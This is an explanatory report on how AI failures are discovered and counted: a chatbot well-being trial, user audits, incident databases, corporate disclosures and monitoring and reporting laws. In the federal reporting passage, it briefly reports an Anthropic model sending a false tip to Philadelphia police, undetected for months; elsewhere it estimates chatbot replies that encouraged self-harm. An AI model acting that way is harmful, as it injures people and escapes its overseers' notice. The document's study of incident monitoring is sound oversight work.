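An experiment can go further by asking people about their lives and assigning the chatbot at random. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups each combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

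Among people with the same amount of daily use, those who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The largest difference was 0.11 points, on a five-point scale of dependence. The advantage was smaller among people who used the chatbot longer each day. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. A four-week trial cannot show whether differences this small fade after the first month or build up over years.

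Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they spent less time with other people. This is the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so heavier use may not have been the cause. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but it could not account for people who turned to the chatbot because their month was going badly. Voice also led people to talk for longer, so comparing voice and text users with equal usage times is no longer a fully randomized comparison.

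Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, which limits what it can establish about chatbots in general. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In the one-week study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each session with a companion chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in a comparison group without one. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the whole decline.

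The four-week trial still measured how people felt and how much they saw of others, which conversation records omit. It could do so because the participants had agreed to it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that they explicitly consented to researchers analysing their individual data and received $100 each. With that consent, the researchers could follow each person from week to week and connect their chats with their answers, which removing identifiers normally prevents.

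They also knew each participant's sex, so they could look for unequal effects. In an exploratory analysis, women ended the month socialising less than men, after adjusting for how much each participant socialised at the start. If the chatbot caused this difference and it grew every month, it would be a slow-moving inequity. But the researchers examined many personal characteristics, so the difference could be due to chance, and it could also have arisen over the same four weeks without any chatbot. Testing whether the chatbot caused it would take a longer trial in which some people go without one, with enough men and women in each group to compare the effect between them.

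## Reports from users, incident databases and development teams

Most of the methods described so far begin with a question that a researcher or company chose. Failures are also discovered when people who use a system, or are harmed by it, notice something wrong and report it. These reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

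### Users who test systems themselves

In an algorithm audit, someone repeatedly gives a system inputs and studies its outputs to learn how it behaves. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe a version that people carry out during ordinary use of a product. A user notices a troubling result, tries variations to understand it and tells others. Shen and colleagues argue from several real cases that users can find harmful behaviour that organised audits miss, whether or not they know how the algorithm works. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that users in such cases came together and tested their suspicions of bias without anyone organising them.

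The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because people tend to share surprising results and forget dull ones. Suppose 10,000 people each give a photo-cropping program five pictures, each showing a man and a woman, and the program decides at random whom to keep. About 310 of them will see it keep the man all five times, and they are the most likely to post about it. Readers of those posts would conclude that the program is biased. To find out whether it is, somebody has to repeat the test on new pictures and record every result.

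*WeAudit* (2025) presents a workflow and software meant to make users' findings easier for companies to act on. Its developers evaluated both in a user study and in interviews with users and industry practitioners. The evaluation mainly produced guidelines for designing such tools.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) add AI agents to the auditing process. One agent suggests prompts that might produce harmful replies, and the user tries them. A second points out possible failures for the user to consider, and a third drafts a report. A fourth combines reports from many sessions on a dashboard, where developers decide which findings to pursue.

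This should save users time, but it could also narrow what they look for. Users are valuable auditors largely because they notice problems that nobody has listed, and the agent's suggestions may draw their attention away from these. Asking users to write down their own concerns before they see the agent's suggestions would reduce that risk.

### How incident databases collect reports

An incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections, was inspired by aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that most AI failures get no such investigation. The database relies mainly on news stories, which rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer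 to avoid the same mistake.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor than the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, rates the reports in the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own, as described in its *Harm Taxonomy*.

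| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Reports that contributors submit, mostly news articles | Groups of news articles from a media-monitoring service | The AI Incident Database |
| Who sorts the reports | Human editors | Language models | A language model |
| What they record | Alleged harms and near harms | Incidents, and hazards that could plausibly lead to one | The severity of 13 kinds of harm, on five levels |
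| Size in the first half of 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database |

A small group of people strongly influences what enters the AI Incident Database. Most of its 5,866 submissions (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some also search for cases.

Incidents can be added to a database long after they happen. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a recent case in which an AI note-taker had added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. It also listed a case that a local news station had covered in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant had used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. A chart of entries by date added would show both as new in 2026.

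Duplicates are a bigger problem in the OECD monitor. It groups articles within a moving four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after an event may be recorded as a separate incident. It also includes general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had responded badly to users at risk of self-harm, and found 77 entries for 2025. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

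Companies could fill many of the gaps in these records but seldom do. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had an official response, such as a statement from the developer. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system received little or no formal response, even though the company was easy to identify.

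### What the recorded incidents have in common

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not been using the system, such as someone whose face appeared in a fake pornographic image. A company that studies only its own users would learn little about these harms.

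In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned a main cause to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. They attributed 779 to how people had deployed, designed or governed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to model failures and 59 to the handling of private data. Deployment can be the cause when, for example, a company puts a chatbot that is acceptable for adults in an app used by 13-year-olds, and it discusses unsuitable topics with them.

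These totals depend on difficult judgements. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a failure of the model, but they note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably have chosen the missing check as the main cause. The coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers call these findings provisional.

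The study supports the view that testing a model alone misses many failures, but its title is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Jiao and colleagues did not check which systems had passed safety benchmarks before the incidents, so ordinary tests might have caught some of the 196 model failures if anyone had run them.

Company filings offer a way to check whether businesses had warned of the harms that later occurred. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched these filings to 1,901 incidents by type of risk:

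| Whether the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Never | 950 (50.0%) |

Filings covered 67% of technical failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Fewer than 2% of the incidents appeared in the company's own reports. The share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

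A match does not mean that a company foresaw a particular failure. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample relied on a general statement about the company's AI as a whole, which is too broad to predict much. A missing disclosure also does not prove that the company was unaware of a risk, because the company may have expected the harm to affect other people without costing its investors money.

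### Who finds the failures

Outsiders find most of the failures that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

The researchers acknowledge that problems fixed quietly are probably missing from their data, so internal monitoring may find more than 5% of failures. Suppose companies find 500 faults themselves and fix 495 before anyone outside hears about them, and the other five reach the database. Outsiders find another 100, of which 95 reach the database. Internal monitoring would then account for 5% of the database's entries but 83% of the faults found.

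They also looked for signs that companies had followed rules on monitoring and reporting. Their program searched the incident reports for relevant keywords and used details such as how each failure was discovered. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. But a missing keyword is weak evidence that there was no monitoring, because a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest, for example, has little reason to describe how the software supplier monitored its product.

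The coding by Mumtaz and colleagues is not evidence that anyone broke the law. They state that it does not replace a legal judgement. Their sample also includes incidents from as early as 2020, before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect even later.

They found at least partial compliance with the EU monitoring rule in 87.5% of the incidents that companies had detected internally, compared with 5.3% of the others. This comparison is partly circular because the program used the way an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so incidents found by monitoring were likely to score well. The comparison also cannot show that more monitoring would make companies better at following the other rules.

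### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system a million times in its first year, it causes harm once in every 1,000 uses, and 1% of the harms reach a database. The database will contain 10 incidents. If use quadruples the next year and the rate of harm halves, it will gain 20 incidents that year. The yearly count will have doubled even though each use is half as risky. If journalists also become more interested and the share recorded rises to 2%, the second year's count will be 40.

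Researchers therefore need an estimate of exposure, the amount of use against which to set a count of failures. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful events to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates both harm and exposure in two periods and places the trend in one of four categories:

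| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak, the analyst declines to classify the trend. Mengesha and colleagues declined to do so for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how many attacks they attempt.

The researchers' main example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that 4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate of harm fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the researchers assign a probability of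 58.6% to "mitigating" and 9.8% to "escalating", with the remainder unclassifiable.

The researchers estimated those millions of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of poor replies that OpenAI had reported for its models in "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. They assumed that other companies' chatbots performed equally well. OpenAI's models probably do worse in challenging conversations than in typical ones, so the totals may be much too high.

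The fall in the rate also comes entirely from OpenAI's figures, which improved with newer models. The example therefore shows clearly why exposure matters, but it is weak evidence that chatbots have become safer in use. A better estimate would need a random sample of real conversations from several companies, checked in the same way each year.

### Why slow-moving inequities rarely become incidents

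Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, one in 64 would appear in the database.

A slowly growing inequity can easily be missed at the first stage. In the earlier lending example, where one group's approval rate fell by 0.2 percentage points a month, the lender would refuse about 1,330 extra people over three years. They would make up about 7% of the group's refusals, and none of them could tell that the decline had caused their refusal. A journalist would have no single event to write about.

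The way databases define an incident also makes it harder to record diffuse harms, which build up across many events. Li and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public repository they used, both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. The MIT tracker also rates one incident at a time, and its makers warn that it does not capture diffuse harms.

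Gaps in reporting affect which problems seem most urgent. In the study of incidents involving children, 316 concerned sexualisation, such as fake nude images, and 79 concerned addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence builds up privately and rarely produces an event that anyone reports, so these numbers cannot show which problem affects more children. Software that shows designers past incidents also misses harms that go unreported.

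Some inequities do reach the databases, usually after someone has compared the groups in a lawsuit or an academic study, so the database only records what was already discovered. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies for harms too diffuse or private for individual reports.

### Why development teams miss failures

Interviews with developers help explain why outsiders often notice a problem first. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. One engineer said that after releasing a model, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite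 running user studies.

Many teams did not know which groups to check. Race and gender were obvious candidates, but for a program that marks essays, the important difference might be whether the writer is a native speaker. Complaints did not always lead to quick repairs. Customers told one team that its image captioning system misidentified major celebrities from some countries. The team could not easily find better pictures because none of its members knew what those celebrities looked like.

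Small user studies could also miss some groups of users. A researcher working on chatbots described recruiting eight or ten participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen participants will include nobody from it. Other teams could not compare groups because they had no data on users' race or gender. In US schools, for instance, privacy law or district policy often prevents companies from collecting this data.

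Teams also had little incentive to look for unfairness. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none. Many interviewees worked on fairness in their own time. When a complaint arrived, they struggled to tell whether it was isolated or part of a pattern, and they needed more examples to persuade colleagues to act. Teams generally looked more actively for security risks than for unfairness.

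One team used carefully chosen test data to discover that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses. But among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed.

Holstein and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and by approaching teams whose products had already received bad press. The researchers think their participants may have been unusually motivated to improve fairness, in which case other teams may have been doing less about it. The study also predates today's chatbots, so its percentages are a poor guide to current practice.

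More recent studies suggest that some obstacles remain. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and reports that monitoring creates extra work, because staff have to learn, connect, configure and manage the tools. A team with no time set aside for this work may miss failures that its monitoring software could detect.

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety in companies, government, civil society and research. The participants consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, and which ones mattered for their own work. Of the 44 people who answered a questionnaire, many of them from the same group, 90% said a project to measure this was needed. People who agree to discuss incident monitoring probably value it more than most,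 but their answers suggest that even specialists lack reliable figures on trends.

### Duties to monitor and report

The law could require companies to look for failures and disclose them, but as of December 2026 the main European requirements have little practical effect. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and lending, to monitor them after release. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths and violations of fundamental rights, to national authorities.

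In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules defining high-risk systems and setting their requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The text setting the new dates does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter of the Act. Before the change, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But incident reporting is required only for high-risk systems, so the duty can hardly bind anyone until the rules defining those systems take effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU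 ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before the change became law, lists monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed obligations. In practice, most providers probably have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply.

Even after those dates, the public may learn little from the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the Act does not specify how companies should analyse their monitoring data. A lender could monitor its overall accuracy without comparing groups statistically, which would reveal an inequity that develops slowly.

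New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much narrower. It applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models and requires them to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It does not require the reports to be made public. California has a similar law, and neither law would require a lender or employer to report a biased scoring system.

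In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) welcome the New York law, which also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. But they object that the law selects models by the computing power and money used to train them, when risk also depends on how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. They also recommend extending reporting beyond developers, who often cannot see what happens after someone else downloads and runs their model.

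The US federal government began building its own reporting process in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that also covers near misses. Even companies can be slow to detect incidents involving their own models. In one recent case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October.

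Medical devices have had reporting rules for much longer than AI systems. In the United States, manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. These rules apply to AI products that the agency regulates as devices. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the reporting duty for medical devices to violations of fundamental rights, because separate device rules cover injuries and deaths.

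Reporting rules based on individual events still do little to reveal unequal error rates. In the earlier example of a model that misses 10% of cases in one group and 12% in another, a manufacturer could report every missed case, and the difference would remain hidden unless somebody also recorded each patient's group and counted the cases the model caught.
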